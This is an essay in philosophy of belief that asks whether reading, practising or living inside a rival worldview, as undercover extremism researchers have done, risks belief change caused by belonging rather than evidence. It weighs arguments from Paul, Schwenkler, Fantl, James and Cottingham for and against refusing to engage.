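# Does immersing yourself in a rival worldview risk unwarranted belief change?

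## What immersion is, and when a change of belief is unwarranted

People who want to understand a worldview they reject often read its authors with some sympathy, argue its case, join in its practices or live among its holders. Philosophers, anthropologists, sociologists and psychologists have asked whether these people risk adopting the worldview for reasons that have little to do with its truth. They have also asked what people lose by not immersing themselves in this way.

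Julia Ebner, an Austrian researcher who studies extremism, came close to changing her mind in this way. While working at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a London think tank, she felt she had reached the limit of what she could learn from outside, TIME reported. To find out how extremist groups recruit and why members stay, she spent two years joining them under five invented identities. One group was a forum called Red Pill Women, whose roughly 30,000 members also go by "Trad Wives" and advised one another on raising their "sexual market value" and on their duties to their husbands. By her third week, Ebner writes in *I Went Undercover With The 'Trad Wives'*, she was getting used to openly misogynist remarks. She had also just come out of a painful break-up. When a member called Marie told another newcomer that feminism had brainwashed women, Ebner found herself wondering, "What if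 she's right?" She told herself to stop, and later left the forum. She credits her exit to having known the steps and signs of radicalisation before she joined.

Suppose Ebner had stayed and come to share the Trad Wives' beliefs. Most readers would think that something had gone wrong. The problem is how she would have come to hold those beliefs. In the exchanges she recounts, Marie offers no evidence for her claims about what men want, and Ebner attributes her own wavering to a moment of weakness and to the group's dynamics. Saying that the Trad Wives are mistaken doesn't explain the problem well enough, since Marie would have said the same about anyone who left for feminism. Does immersion usually change people's beliefs in this way, and could someone tell while it was happening to them?

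### Worldviews, and how deep a person can go

A worldview is a connected set of beliefs, values and standards of evidence through which a person interprets events. The standards cause most of the difficulty. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the historian of science Thomas Kuhn argued that a scientist who learns a paradigm (roughly, a scientific community's shared framework) acquires "theory, methods, and standards together, usually in an inextricable mixture". Gravity is one of his examples. Many seventeenth-century physicists explained nature by particles pushing on one another, and they regarded an attraction built into matter as the kind of occult quality that science had got rid of. Some rejected Newton's theory because it did not explain gravity. By the middle of the next century, almost everyone had abandoned the old standard and accepted innate attraction, because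 they could not do physics without Newton's theory and could not make it fit that standard. Kuhn concluded that rival camps argue partly in circles, with each doing fairly well by its own criteria and falling short of its opponent's.

The Trad Wives had a cruder version of this standard. A forum rule required conversations to start from "traditional evolutionary psychology or an anti-feminist premise", and Marie explained a newcomer's doubts as the after-effect of brainwashing. Anyone who adopts that standard can no longer treat a doubt as a reason against the worldview.

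Immersion means deliberately taking up a worldview's ways of reading, talking, acting or living in order to understand it. The purpose matters, so a child raised in a faith is not immersed in this sense, nor is a seeker who joins a church hoping to believe.

The shallowest form of immersion is sympathetic reading. Bertrand Russell, in *A History of Western Philosophy* (1945), advised students of a philosopher to begin with "a kind of hypothetical sympathy" until they know how it feels to believe the theories, and only then to turn critical again. Even this mild form involves trying on the belief. A debater who has to argue the other side's case goes further, since she must find her own arguments for it and make them persuasive. Taking part in a worldview's practices goes further still, as when an atheist sings and prays at a revival meeting.

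The deepest form of immersion is living and working among people who hold the worldview. Anthropologists do this professionally, and their old phrase for adopting the outlook of the people they studied was "going native". The sociologist Pete Simi did it with American white-power groups. Narratively's *Secret Life of the Professor Who Lives with Nazis* describes a drunken skinhead pointing him out to a friend as "the guy who wants to study us". Simi's hosts knew he was a researcher, while Ebner's did not know who they were dealing with, so depth and disguise are separate matters. Depth may also be a poor guide to danger, since Ebner's near miss came after a few weeks of typing messages in a forum.

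### Understanding, acting and believing

Understanding a worldview means being able to predict how its holders would interpret a new event, and to see why that interpretation strikes them as reasonable. This does not require agreement. *Kuhn on Translation* (2024) examines Kuhn's later comparison of scientists on either side of a revolution to separate language communities whose members must become translators, and a translator can render a sentence faithfully without asserting it. Acting as if a claim were true, which philosophers call "acceptance", differs from both understanding and believing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doxastic Voluntarism* (2024) gives politeness and high stakes as ordinary reasons to accept a claim without believing it.

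In *I spent a year undercover as a far-right activist*, Harry Shukman describes posing as "Chris" for the anti-extremism organisation HOPE not hate and getting into nine racist groups. He protested against refugees, helped racist candidates stand for election, and handed out leaflets identifying a refugee hotel, which arsonists attacked months later. He reports nightmares, guilt and some sympathy for the lonely younger members, but no movement towards their politics. He and his colleagues would rehearse lines for three or four hours beforehand, which probably helped him remember that he was pretending.

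Shukman's and Ebner's accounts are good evidence that a person can act on a worldview for a long time without believing it, but poor evidence of how often people manage this. An investigator who came to agree with the group he joined would be unlikely to write an exposé, so published accounts come mostly from people whose opinions didn't change.

Surprise is one sign that someone believes a claim rather than merely acting as if it were true. In *The Powers that Bind* (2014), Neil Levy and Eric Mandelbaum point out that a believer is more surprised if the claim turns out false, while someone who has just decided to rely on it in her reasoning is no more surprised than she would have been before deciding. Mandelbaum holds a more alarming view, that merely entertaining a claim causes a person to believe it, but he and Levy set this aside as far from the mainstream. If it were right, Russell's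 sympathetic reader would already believe what she read on the first page, and the question would be how well she could shed those beliefs afterwards.

### Indirect control over belief

Hardly anyone thinks that people can believe whatever they like just by deciding to. No sum of money would get most people to believe that the sky is green. But they can choose what to read, what to do and whom to see, and those choices often change their beliefs.

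The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following the philosopher William Alston, distinguishes several kinds of control. A person can picture a pine tree just by deciding to. To form a belief about the first word on page 3 of a book, she has to decide to look at the page, and once she looks, she forms the belief automatically. Some changes resemble training for a marathon, in that a person works towards a particular belief over months with no guarantee of success. People also influence their beliefs without aiming at any particular one. For example, someone who spends more time with relatives of different politics may find her own politics shifting.

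Immersion is mostly like those dinners. The immersed person wants to understand, and a change in her beliefs is a by-product, though one she might have foreseen. By contrast, Pascal advised the unbeliever who wants faith to attend mass and take holy water in order to acquire the belief itself.

A minority of philosophers defend believing at will, usually for special cases. Rik Peels imagines a mind-reading scientist who will pay ten dollars to anyone who comes to believe that he will receive ten dollars, so the belief makes itself true. Believing a worldview does not make it true. The experiments on this subject mostly concern how people talk about belief. Turri, Rose and Buckwalter found that non-philosophers tend to agree that people can choose their beliefs. Nottelmann and colleagues then showed that people will call a belief "chosen" even when someone acquired it by obviously indirect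 means. Cusimano and Goodwin found that people think others have more power than they themselves do to change their beliefs voluntarily. A convert's change of mind may therefore look much more like a decision to her old friends than it did to her.

People who control their beliefs only indirectly are still partly responsible for them. Levy and Mandelbaum argue that people readily form beliefs for reasons unrelated to truth, and that once they know this, they have a duty to avoid whatever triggers it. Part of their evidence is a 1954 study in which Hastorf and Cantril showed Princeton and Dartmouth students the same film of a rough football game between their colleges. On average, the Princeton students counted twice as many infractions by Dartmouth's players as the Dartmouth students did. Loyalty affected even a simple count of fouls, but these students already belonged to their colleges,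 so the study cannot show that joining a group for research would have the same effect.

People who bring themselves to a belief by spending time with believers do not usually feel they were talked into it. Their view of the evidence changes too, so the belief seems to them well supported on independent grounds. We therefore learn little by asking a convert whether she has good reasons.

### Learning, recruitment and plain error

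A change of belief is unwarranted if something other than evidence or good argument caused it. This holds even if the new belief is true, because a bad process sometimes produces a true belief by luck. As John Schwenkler observes in *Risking Belief* (2020), propaganda and emotional manipulation are objectionable ways of acquiring beliefs even when the beliefs are true.

Learning is a change of belief caused by evidence, argument or new understanding that bears on whether the view is true. Recruitment is a change of belief caused by belonging, habit, reward or pressure, and it would have happened in much the same way if the view were false. Some unwarranted changes are neither, such as when someone reading alone is persuaded by an invalid argument.

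Cause and truth can combine in four ways:

| | The new belief is true | The new belief is false |
|---|---|---|
| **Evidence or argument caused the change** | A creationist takes a biology course, works through the evidence and accepts evolution. | An eighteenth-century chemist accepts phlogiston, a supposed ingredient of metals, because it explains why metals are so alike. |
| **Belonging or pressure caused the change** | A creationist accepts evolution to stop his flatmates' teasing and never looks at the evidence. | A lonely teenager joins a far-right group for company and adopts its claim that a plot exists to replace white populations. |

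The chemist did nothing wrong. The teased student's belief is true, but he would have dropped it just as easily in a different flat. As for the teenager, Ebner told New Humanist that many newcomers to the groups she joined came for social reasons, and that some of the youngest knew very little about the ideology.

Real cases usually mix social influence with evidence. Friends offer approval but also recommend books, and the agreement of well-informed people is itself a kind of evidence. Immersion also teaches people a lot about those who hold a worldview, which is easy to confuse with learning that the worldview is correct. In Social Science Space's *Julia Ebner on Violent Extremism* (2024), Ebner says that her undercover work shaped her later academic questions and showed her human layers of radicalisation that had been abstract to her. Spending three weeks among the Trad Wives provides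 decent evidence about why women join, but much weaker evidence about whether feminism has ruined their marriages.

Two terms from probability make the distinction more precise. A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability. A likelihood ratio is how many times as probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Someone who encounters the evidence should multiply her odds on the claim by that ratio. If her credence is 0.1, or odds of 1 to 9, evidence with a ratio of 3 should move her to odds of 1 to 3, a credence of 0.25. A ratio of 1 should leave her credence unchanged.

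A group is about as likely to welcome newcomers warmly whether its doctrine is true or false, so a warm welcome has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Ebner found that jihadist and white-nationalist groups both offered recognition, brotherhood and a higher purpose. Their doctrines contradict each other, so the warmth cannot show which of them, if any, is right. Being recruited often amounts to becoming more confident in a doctrine because of such experiences.

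Staying at 0.1 after meeting evidence with a ratio of 3 is also an error. The mathematician W. K. Clifford held in 1877 that believing on insufficient evidence is always wrong, and William James replied that some beliefs that go beyond the evidence are worth the risk. Clifford's rule alone guards only against believing too much. A creationist who avoids the biology course will never break that rule by accepting evolution too hastily, but he will stay wrong. Joining the forum corrected Ebner's conviction that anti-feminist movements were almost exclusively male. Her readers can now correct the same mistake without joining, so her case does not show that everyone has to immerse themselves.

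Schwenkler, taking up a puzzle from the philosopher L. A. Paul, argues that a person can reasonably refuse to immerse herself in a rival worldview when she has grounds to expect that the resulting change in her beliefs would leave her knowing less. Others answer that some of the relevant evidence is available only from inside the worldview, so anyone who refuses is judging without it. Many fieldworkers have relied on a third approach, bracketing, which means taking part in a practice while suspending judgement on whether its beliefs are true. If bracketing works reliably, there is much less reason to refuse. But if the decisive evidence is available only to people who stop suspending judgement, those who bracket will miss it.

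## The case for refusing to enter

### Paul's paradox of empathy

In *The Paradox of Empathy*, L. A. Paul (2021) accepts the truism that anyone who cares about the truth should be open to new evidence, including evidence against what she already believes, and argues that it leads to a paradox. To judge a worldview fairly, a person has to take up the standpoint of someone who holds it, because from outside she sees its conclusions without seeing why anyone finds them compelling. Taking up that standpoint may change her, including how she weighs evidence. She can't work out beforehand what she will think afterwards, because she can only reason with the mind she has now. So trying to judge the worldview fairly could damage her judgement, and she would not notice, because she would use that damaged judgement to assess the result and would approve of it.

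The idea that she can't work it out beforehand comes from Paul's earlier book *Transformative Experience* (2014). A transformative experience teaches a person something she could not have known without having it, and changes what she cares about. Having a first child is the standard example. A woman who doesn't want children might come to love being a mother, but that doesn't show she should have a child, because motherhood would have changed her preferences. Paul asks, in a passage Schwenkler quotes, where the line is between learning from an experience and letting it control what one wants.

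The difficulty is easier to see if we change a detail in Homer's story of Ulysses and the Sirens, which Paul cites. In the *Odyssey*, the sorceress Circe warns Ulysses that the Sirens' song lures sailors to their deaths. He plugs his crew's ears with wax and has them tie him to the mast, so that he can listen without steering for the rocks. The Sirens promise him knowledge, but he trusts Circe, so he can decide in advance to discount whatever he wants while they sing. Now suppose that Circe never warned him. He knows only that men who stop to listen never want to leave, and that they claim to have understood something. He couldn't tell from the deck whether the song had driven them mad or they had learned truths that made their old lives look poor. The ropes would keep him on the ship, but they wouldn't stop his beliefs from changing.

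Paul thinks her paradox explains some standoffs over religion. A believer may tell a sceptic that she will see the evidence for God once she opens herself to faith, as William James and Alvin Plantinga have argued in different ways. The sceptic answers that the evidence naturally looks good to people who have talked themselves into faith. But the believer can refuse to try doubting for the same reason, since she might lose the ability to recognise God if she got used to explaining religious experience away. Each expects that changing sides would damage her judgement and that she would be glad afterwards that she had done it. The reasoning is equally good on both sides, so it can't show which of them is right to stay put. Marie of the Trad Wives could also use it to avoid feminist books, and a feminist could use it to avoid Marie's forum.

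As Webb and Rosenbaum (2025) point out in *Unbound Odysseus*, Paul combines her case for a closed mind with the view that people owe it to themselves to stay open to "revelation and discovery", which takes some playfulness and optimism. Webb and Rosenbaum use psychoanalytic theory to address the paradox of both seeking transformation and fearing it. They describe four "existential-relational positions", which differ in how a person relates to other people and to what she can know, and suggest that a developmental account of this kind might dissolve the paradox. The account may well explain why one person finds a rival worldview exciting and another finds it threatening. It does less to address the risk of false belief, because a playful and secure person can pick up false beliefs too, and an anxious one may be right to stay away.

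Paul's argument is strongest where immersion transforms people. Someone who spends a weekend reading an opponent's book will probably keep her standards. She can also ask people who immersed themselves further, including some who joined and then left, how it changed them. Almost any serious conversation could corrupt her standards, so the mere possibility is a weak reason to refuse. She needs some idea of how likely corruption is and what she would miss by staying away.

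### Knowing and merely believing

Schwenkler applies Paul's puzzle about preferences to beliefs, which he thinks makes it more pressing. A person whose tastes change may lose nothing, but a person who acquires many false beliefs is worse off even if she is delighted with them. In one of his examples, a secret agent sent to infiltrate an extremist group has to allow for the chance that its members will soften her opposition. Schwenkler considers four responses to such a risk and finds them all inadequate.

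Schwenkler describes one attitude, which he calls "Stand Pat", in which a person treats her present belief as a fixed point, so anything that might dislodge it counts as a harm. She might still run the risk for the sake of her friends, or because she expects to learn many other truths. But the more central the belief is to her life, the less willing she is to risk it for such benefits, until losing it looks like a kind of death. Schwenkler allows that this attitude could sometimes be rational, but as a general policy it would stop people from learning anything that mattered to them.

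The opposite policy, "Risk It," is to open oneself to every argument and experience, confident that the truth will win. Schwenkler thinks this overrates human reasoners. He borrows the phrase "epistemic temptation" from the philosopher Sarah Paul for situations in which a false or unsupported claim seems reasonable, much as a straight stick looks bent in water. Some settings produce a lot of this temptation, and a sensible person considers that before entering them.

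Most people would probably choose "Proceed With Caution", which means going in with one's guard up. Schwenkler objects that nobody keeps her guard up all the time, as Ebner found in her third week on the forum. Schwenkler's second objection is that someone who never lets her guard down may be relying on the very beliefs in question. A fundamentalist who rejects every scientific claim that conflicts with her religion can sit through a whole biology course without opening her mind to any of it.

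The remaining answer is "It Depends". One might say that the decision depends on how well the person can justify the belief she stands to lose. But a conspiracy theorist can usually produce any number of justifications, while many people could say very little in defence of human dignity and would still be right not to risk losing their belief in it. Or the decision might depend on the process, since study and argument are ways of learning, while propaganda and emotional manipulation are ways of controlling what people believe. But people with rival worldviews disagree about which processes are which. An atheist regards a religious revival as emotionally charged hallucination, and a fundamentalist regards evolutionary biology as ideology. If either of them took part and changed her mind, she would also change her mind about the process. They could try to judge the process neutrally by setting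 aside every belief in dispute, but if the belief at stake is central enough to a worldview, they may have too little left to judge with.

Schwenkler's own answer depends on the difference between knowing something and merely believing it. In his example, a man hurries home to turn off his stove. If the stove is off, he is going home because he believes it is on, not because it is on. If he turned it off before leaving and someone else switched it on again, his belief is true, but only by luck, and the belief still explains his trip. The fact that the stove is on explains his trip only if he knows that it is on.

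Schwenkler distinguishes between two similar pieces of reasoning. The first is "This claim is true, and going there would make me disbelieve it, so I should stay away." The second is "I believe this claim, and going there would make me disbelieve it, so I should stay away." Schwenkler thinks the first is good reasoning for someone who knows the claim, but the second isn't good enough for anyone. So an academic who knows that an extremist worldview is false may decline a project that threatens to draw her into it. A man who shuts out the mainstream media to protect himself from "globalist propaganda" has only his belief to go on, so he lacks the same justification, even if he happens to be right about something.

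This also lets Schwenkler restore the distinction between learning and control. People know that weighing public evidence is a good way to find out the age of the Earth and that reading ancient myths literally is a bad one, and they can rely on that knowledge when deciding which to do. Someone who believes, but doesn't know, that there is no God therefore has good reason to read philosophical arguments for God's existence. She has no such reason to spend time with an emotionally manipulative cult, and she can see this from knowing how the cult works on people, even if she doesn't know that its doctrine is false.

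The obvious objection is that the man avoiding globalist propaganda also thinks he knows the truth. Like everybody else, he reasons from what he takes to be the facts, not from the premise that he believes them. Schwenkler, who credits the philosopher Kyla Ebels-Duggan with pressing him on this, makes three replies. First, people can misjudge which of their beliefs they hold most firmly or can justify best, so advice to act on those beliefs has a similar problem. Second, people can know something without knowing that they know it, so they can have a good reason without being able to confirm that it is one. Third, he set out to explain how refusal could ever be rational, not to provide a method for deciding when it is.

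These replies save the explanation, but they don't help anyone who has to decide whether to enter a rival worldview. An onlooker who already knows that the extremists are wrong can tell the academic from the conspiracy theorist, but neither of those two can tell which one they are by going over the argument, because it seems the same to both. The part about learning and control helps somewhat more, since people who disagree about a doctrine can often agree about whether its followers are lying to newcomers.

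Schwenkler ends by admitting he is disappointed. He had hoped, for broadly religious reasons, to show that there is always a rational way out of a mistaken worldview. He now thinks someone could lack one, because she might know too little to judge which experiences would improve her understanding. If she does get out, she may do so because someone she loves invited her somewhere and she went for that person's sake.

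### Fantl's argument for a closed mind

Schwenkler wants people who merely believe something, rather than know it, to welcome arguments. Like Schwenkler, Jeremy Fantl argues that knowledge can give people a reason to refuse to engage. He thinks people quite often know controversial things, and that when they do, they are entitled to close their minds even to arguments in which they can find no mistake. His 2018 book, *The Limitations of the Open Mind*, opens with a speech Richard Swinburne gave to the Society of Christian Philosophers in 2016, in which Swinburne argued that homosexual acts are wrong because God has forbidden them. When people objected, Swinburne's defenders complained that they hadn't engaged with his arguments. Fantl thinks many of the objectors had no duty to do so.

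His definition of open-mindedness requires a person to be willing to lower her confidence in her own view if she spends significant time with an opposing argument, finds every step compelling and can't find a flaw. If she is unwilling to do this, she is closed-minded, however patiently she listens. She can still believe something fully and be open-minded about it, because she may think it quite possible that someone will produce an argument she can't answer.

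The argument then goes as follows:

1. People sometimes know that an argument is misleading, meaning that its conclusion is false, even though they can't find the flaw or haven't heard the details.
2. If someone knows a fact that is a decisive reason for doing something, she should do it. If she knows that a glass contains petrol, she should not drink from it.
3. In ordinary situations, the fact that an argument is misleading is a decisive reason not to lower one's confidence in response to it.

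It follows that people should sometimes be closed-minded. This is uncontroversial for trick proofs that 1 = 0, or for Zeno's arguments that nothing moves, which most people reject without being able to refute. Fantl extends the conclusion to ethics, politics, religion and science. Someone who knows that Lee Harvey Oswald acted alone in killing President Kennedy should not lower her confidence because of a clever argument for a conspiracy, even if she can't find the flaw in it.

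Philosophers have known a version of this argument since the 1970s as the dogmatism paradox, associated with Saul Kripke and Gilbert Harman, and most have taken its conclusion as a sign that the reasoning contains a mistake. Harman replied that new evidence can destroy knowledge. Once a person has heard an opposing argument, she may no longer know that it is misleading, so she can't use that knowledge to dismiss it. Fantl agrees that this happens. He thinks that if many historians testified that George Washington was not the first American president, their listeners would stop knowing that he was. But before the historians speak, a viewer at home still knows it, so by Fantl's principle she apparently ought to change the channel then. This is harmless if she really does know, but the same habit would be disastrous for someone who only thinks she does.

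Ballantyne (2024) raises this worry about advice in *Let Me Think About It More*, part of a journal symposium on the book. On controversial topics, people disagree about who knows what, and a person can know something without being able to tell that she knows it. He doubts that Fantl meant to guide anyone's inquiry. Fantl replies that he didn't, or at least not completely. If a dish contains no peanuts, one can safely serve it to a guest with a peanut allergy, and this is true even though a cook who is wrong about the peanuts may kill someone.

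The comparison is fair up to a point, but a cook can check an ingredient by reading its label, whereas someone who wonders whether she knows that her own worldview is right would normally find out by looking at the best case against it. On Fantl's view, she should look with an open mind if she doesn't know, but not if she does. She can't tell whether she should look with an open mind until she has already done so.

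Ballantyne also suggests a gentler account of open-mindedness, as a commitment to keep thinking as new information comes in, with no settled plan about whether to change one's view. Fantl replies with the example of a man who is asked whether he would rob a bank if the guard were unarmed and the vault open. The man says that he'd have to see, and that it might depend on how many customers were around, which means he is willing to rob a bank. A scholar who spends her life studying Zeno, without ever thinking that motion might be an illusion, keeps thinking but is not open-minded. Fantl seems to be right about this, so a person who joins a group to study it and tells herself that she'll see how she feels has already agreed that it may change her mind.

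### Amateurs and convincing arguments

Fantl argues that an amateur can sometimes keep knowledge that an expert would lose when neither can find a flaw in the same argument. His reason is that unsurprising evidence is weak evidence. A fair coin often lands heads twice in a row, so two heads hardly suggest that a coin is biased. Similarly, people who know no statistics should expect misleading statistical arguments to fool them, so their failure to find a flaw in a statistical argument is only weak evidence that it is right.

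Suppose an amateur finds a statistical argument for some claim flawless nine times in ten when the claim is true and eight times in ten when it is false. Her finding it flawless then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 divided by 0.8, or about 1.1, so a credence of 0.05 in the claim should rise to about 0.056. An expert also finds the argument flawless nine times in ten when the claim is true, but only one time in ten when it is false. Her likelihood ratio is 9, so the same starting credence should rise to about 0.32.

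Scott Alexander, a blogger, reached a similar conclusion from his own experience. He wrote *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013) after a friend in business complained that he couldn't find people with the basic skill of believing arguments. Alexander agreed at first, then decided that this skill would be a terrible idea for most people. In the version he reposted on Slate Star Codex, he recalls reading pseudohistory, including Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos*, which seemed obviously correct to him. Then he read the rebuttals, which seemed so obviously correct that he couldn't believe he had fallen for Velikovsky. The rebuttals to the rebuttals won him back, and he kept changing his mind for several more rounds.

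He escaped Velikovsky's influence by reading other cranks, who were almost as persuasive and contradicted one another. One traced the story of Noah's flood to the loss of Atlantis, and another to a shift in the Earth's orbit. Since most of these arguments had to be wrong and all of them had nearly convinced him, he concluded that he was gullible about ancient history. He now accepts what professors of archaeology think and refuses to let anyone argue him out of it. He writes that if false arguments sound as convincing to him as true ones, then his being convinced by an argument is no evidence either way.

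In the terms used above, Alexander's likelihood ratio is 1. The inference is sound, but he overstates its conclusion when he says he won't admit "even the slightest possibility" that such an argument is right, since the credence he should stick to need not be zero. He trusts his own reasoning on most subjects and applies the policy only to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about, though he thinks less educated people are right to be more defensive.

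His policy has an advantage over Fantl's and Schwenkler's because it doesn't require him to know that Velikovsky is wrong. He only has to know that he is gullible, and his past experience shows that he is. But he got that experience by reading Velikovsky and rival cranks with an open mind. Someone who had refused to read any of them would have much less reason to think herself gullible, and would be relying on the professors without ever having experienced doubt about them.

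Ballantyne makes a related objection to Fantl. Suppose a reader can't find the flaw in an article by tobacco-funded scientists who deny that anyone has shown that smoking causes cancer. Ballantyne agrees that she still knows that smoking causes cancer, but he thinks she knows it because she is aware of a long-standing expert consensus and of the scientists' likely bias, not because she is ignorant of statistics. Fantl would let people reject claims about psychic powers, for instance, because they find them obviously false. Ballantyne answers that a sense of the obvious is reliable only if it has been trained on enough of the relevant evidence, and an amateur's usually hasn't been.

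Fantl also imagines an amateur who realises that if she had become an expert and still found the argument flawless, she would have to change her mind at least a little. She wonders why her laziness should let her keep her opinion. Fantl replies that she should expect the argument to look strong to her, since she doesn't really understand it, and that an expert would probably see where it goes wrong. He adds that nobody needs a degree in moral philosophy to know that some acts are horribly wrong, and that lay people have excellent grounds for believing that the Earth goes round the Sun. He concedes that an amateur may lose her knowledge if she learns that an expert couldn't find the flaw either.

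That concession gives Ballantyne most of what he wants. If an amateur can lose her knowledge because an expert fails to answer an argument, her confidence seems to have rested partly on the assumption that experts could answer it. A person who can't judge a statistical argument against her view also can't judge one for it, so she needs some other basis for the view. In archaeology or medicine she can rely on specialists, but the disputes that separate worldviews are often about who counts as a specialist. No field has agreed authority to settle whether wives should obey their husbands, for example, and the Trad Wives would not have accepted the verdict of a gender studies department.

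### Listening without being open to persuasion

Fantl argues mainly against open-minded engagement, so his argument doesn't rule out someone who won't change her mind reading a worldview's books or sitting in on its meetings purely to understand them. He accepts that this can be worth doing, but he thinks it often goes wrong in another way. She will probably annoy the people she is listening to if she admits that her mind is closed, and she deceives them if she hides it.

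McCormick (2024), in *Comments on Jeremy Fantl's The Limitations of the Open Mind*, is more optimistic. She asks readers to imagine a friend who has lost his job, spent months shut up at home on social media, and begun to repeat parts of QAnon, the conspiracy theory about a secret ring of Satan-worshipping paedophiles in government. She would try to find out what drew him to these beliefs, with no intention of adopting them, and hope that he became secure enough to think again. She thinks she is in less danger of losing what she knows because she never treats the theory as something that might be true.

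McCormick also doesn't accept that keeping quiet about one's opinions has to be deceitful. People talking to a heroin user don't pretend that they might come round to heroin, but they don't announce all their views either. She borrows the philosopher Rae Langton's test for when using someone becomes exploitation, which is whether that person can share the aim. A woman who bakes a cake with a friend because the friend is a better cook is using her, but the friend can share the aim of making a good cake. If the cake is secretly part of a plan to seduce the friend's boyfriend, the friend can't share the aim. McCormick thinks the QAnon believer could share her aim if it is for him to regain control of his own thinking.

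Fantl admits that this can work, especially between close friends, but he thinks it takes an empathetic charm that he lacks. The friend came because he thinks he has discovered an amazing truth and wants someone to go through the evidence point by point, not because he wants counselling. He would talk less freely if he knew that his listener was unwilling to learn from him, and she doesn't tell him because she knows this. Fantl compares her to an estate agent who fails to mention that the sellers of a house are Nazis, which is worse than making the kitchen smell of cinnamon to attract buyers.

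Fantl has the stronger argument in this exchange where strangers are concerned. Researchers in the field often face the choice he describes. Simi chose honesty, while Ebner and Shukman went well beyond staying silent. McCormick's claim about safety is also weaker than it looks. Ebner wavered even though she had not joined the forum to find out whether its members were right. Refusing to treat a belief as a live possibility is a decision about how to handle arguments, and it may give little protection against the effects of loneliness or a group's approval.

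### When refusal is reasonable

Everyone refuses to engage with most worldviews most of the time. Ballantyne points out that Aristotle's library of about 400 books was large for its day, whereas anyone with a phone now has access to far more arguments than she could ever answer. Lack of time is a good reason to leave most of them alone, but it isn't evidence that they are bad arguments. A person who skips a book for lack of time should not become more confident that its author is wrong.

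Someone who refuses to enter a worldview because it might change her mind needs a better reason than her belief that it is false. The strongest reason is usually a fact about how its holders win people over. For example, she can find out that a religious retreat keeps newcomers short of sleep and away from their phones without deciding whether its theology is true, and a member of the group could confirm these practices. Having fallen for similar arguments before is also a good reason, particularly in a field where she can rely on specialists instead. Neither reason does much to justify refusing to read a book, because she can put it down, check what it says and talk it over with people who disagree with it. That is much harder to do from inside a group that has become her whole social life.

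Even a reasonable refusal has drawbacks, and these may fall on other people. Alexander concedes that those who never learn to distrust arguments are more likely to become terrorists or followers of Velikovsky, but he thinks they are also the only people who can discover that something basic and unquestioned is wrong. Fantl opens his book with a passage from Russell, who accepts that open-mindedness has limits in theory but says he would almost always recommend it in practice, because there is nearly always too little of it. If everyone with a sound reason to stay out did so, they would depend on reports from the people who went in. For many questions, such as who joins a far-right group and why, those reports may be nearly as good as going. They would be a poor substitute if a person had to experience the evidence for a worldview herself.

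## The case that some evidence can be had only from inside

Clifford's rule against believing on insufficient evidence works best when a person can collect the evidence before making up her mind. In *The Will to Believe* (1896), James argued that some truths don't allow this. He imagined a man who joins a company of gentlemen, makes no friendly advances and takes nobody's word without proof. His manner would put the others off, so he would never find out how warm they could be. James thought that if there is a God, and God is more like a person than a thing, the evidence "might be forever withheld from us unless we met the hypothesis half-way". He concluded that a rule of thinking is irrational if it would stop someone from recognising a truth that was really there. On this view, a person who refuses to enter a worldview may miss the evidence she needs to judge it.

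### When belief may run ahead of the evidence

James limited this permission to choices that the evidence can't settle and that are live, forced and momentous. A choice is live if both options seem possible to the person choosing. Christianity and agnosticism were both live for James's audience, but the claims of the Mahdi, a redeemer whom many Muslims expect, were not. A choice is forced if the person can't avoid it. Someone deciding whether to go out with or without an umbrella can stay at home, but someone deciding whether to accept a truth can't stay neutral, because waiting means going without it. A choice is momentous if the stakes are high or the chance won't come again, like an invitation to join the explorer Fridtjof Nansen's expedition to the North Pole. Scientific questions rarely meet these conditions, so James thought it wise to suspend judgement on them until the evidence came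 in.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pragmatic Arguments and Belief in God* separates two kinds of truth that James's examples mix. Sometimes a belief helps to make itself true. A few robbers can loot a whole train because each passenger expects to be shot before anyone backs him up. If the passengers all believed that the others would rise with them, they would rise, and nobody would try to rob trains. In other cases, believing only gives a person access to evidence for something that was already true. God's existence would have to be like this, since nobody's faith could bring God into being, so the train example does little to support James's religious conclusion. The man among the gentlemen is a better comparison, but he only has to behave trustingly, and he could do that while still wondering whether they were frauds. James passes over the difference between acting and believing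 because he measures belief by willingness to act. If acting as though a hypothesis were true is enough to get the evidence, a person doesn't have to believe it.

James's requirement that a choice be live is a problem for anyone studying a worldview she rejects, because she will usually find its claims dead. By his rule, she has no right to believe them until something makes them live. He thought that hypotheses mostly die from influences such as fear, prejudice and "the circumpressure of our caste and set", so her sense that a worldview is absurd may itself be unwarranted. But such influences can also make a hypothesis live, as Ebner's break-up seems to have done for Marie's claims about feminism.

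### Practice before belief

John Cottingham, in *The Spiritual Dimension*, recalls many clever debates between theists and atheists in which hardly anyone conceded anything. He thinks such debates start in the wrong place, because religious understanding characteristically comes from taking part in religious life rather than from analysing doctrines. He calls this view "the primacy of praxis". One of his examples is Ignatius Loyola's *Spiritual Exercises*, a sixteenth-century manual that arranges prayers, readings and meditations by the day and the week. The arguments in Descartes's *Meditations* are equally good or bad whether someone spends a day or a term on them, but reading Ignatius's manual in an afternoon is no substitute for doing the exercises.

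In *How to Philosophize about Religion*, Cottingham (2024) compares religious practice to looking at a great painting. At first the viewer is merely willing to stop and look. Looking attentively, she notices more, and what she notices moves her. Being moved makes her look more closely, and she sees things she would have missed before. Someone who insisted on staying detached would never get this far. Cottingham thinks religious practice can likewise change a person emotionally and so open her to evidence that was previously hidden from her. Williams (2023) makes the related argument that ritual gives people new perceptual habits and so changes how the world appears to them.

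Cottingham himself raises the worry that a change in how the world appears could be a delusion rather than an improvement. Winston Smith's training changes his perceptions too, and at the end of George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* he weeps with love for Big Brother. Cottingham begins his answer with an episode from Proust that the philosopher Martha Nussbaum has discussed. Marcel, Proust's hero, examines his feelings carefully and concludes that he no longer loves Albertine. Then the housekeeper tells him that Albertine has left town, and he realizes at once from his anguish that his detached scrutiny had misled him.

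The example works because the question was about Marcel's own feelings, and anguish at losing someone is good evidence of love. A person who feels anguish at the thought of a godless world has evidence only that they long for God. Marcel's pain also contradicted what he had just persuaded himself to believe. Remorse and joy are weaker evidence for someone who has spent a month on exercises that typically produce them.

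Cottingham wants believers to assess their religion critically, by standing back and considering how well their outlook fits with science and with basic moral convictions. Checking against science gives some protection, since it would count against a religion that put the Earth's age at six thousand years. Checking against moral convictions gives less, because living by the outlook may have changed them. For example, a woman who has spent a year among the Trad Wives might find that obeying her husband fits her convictions.

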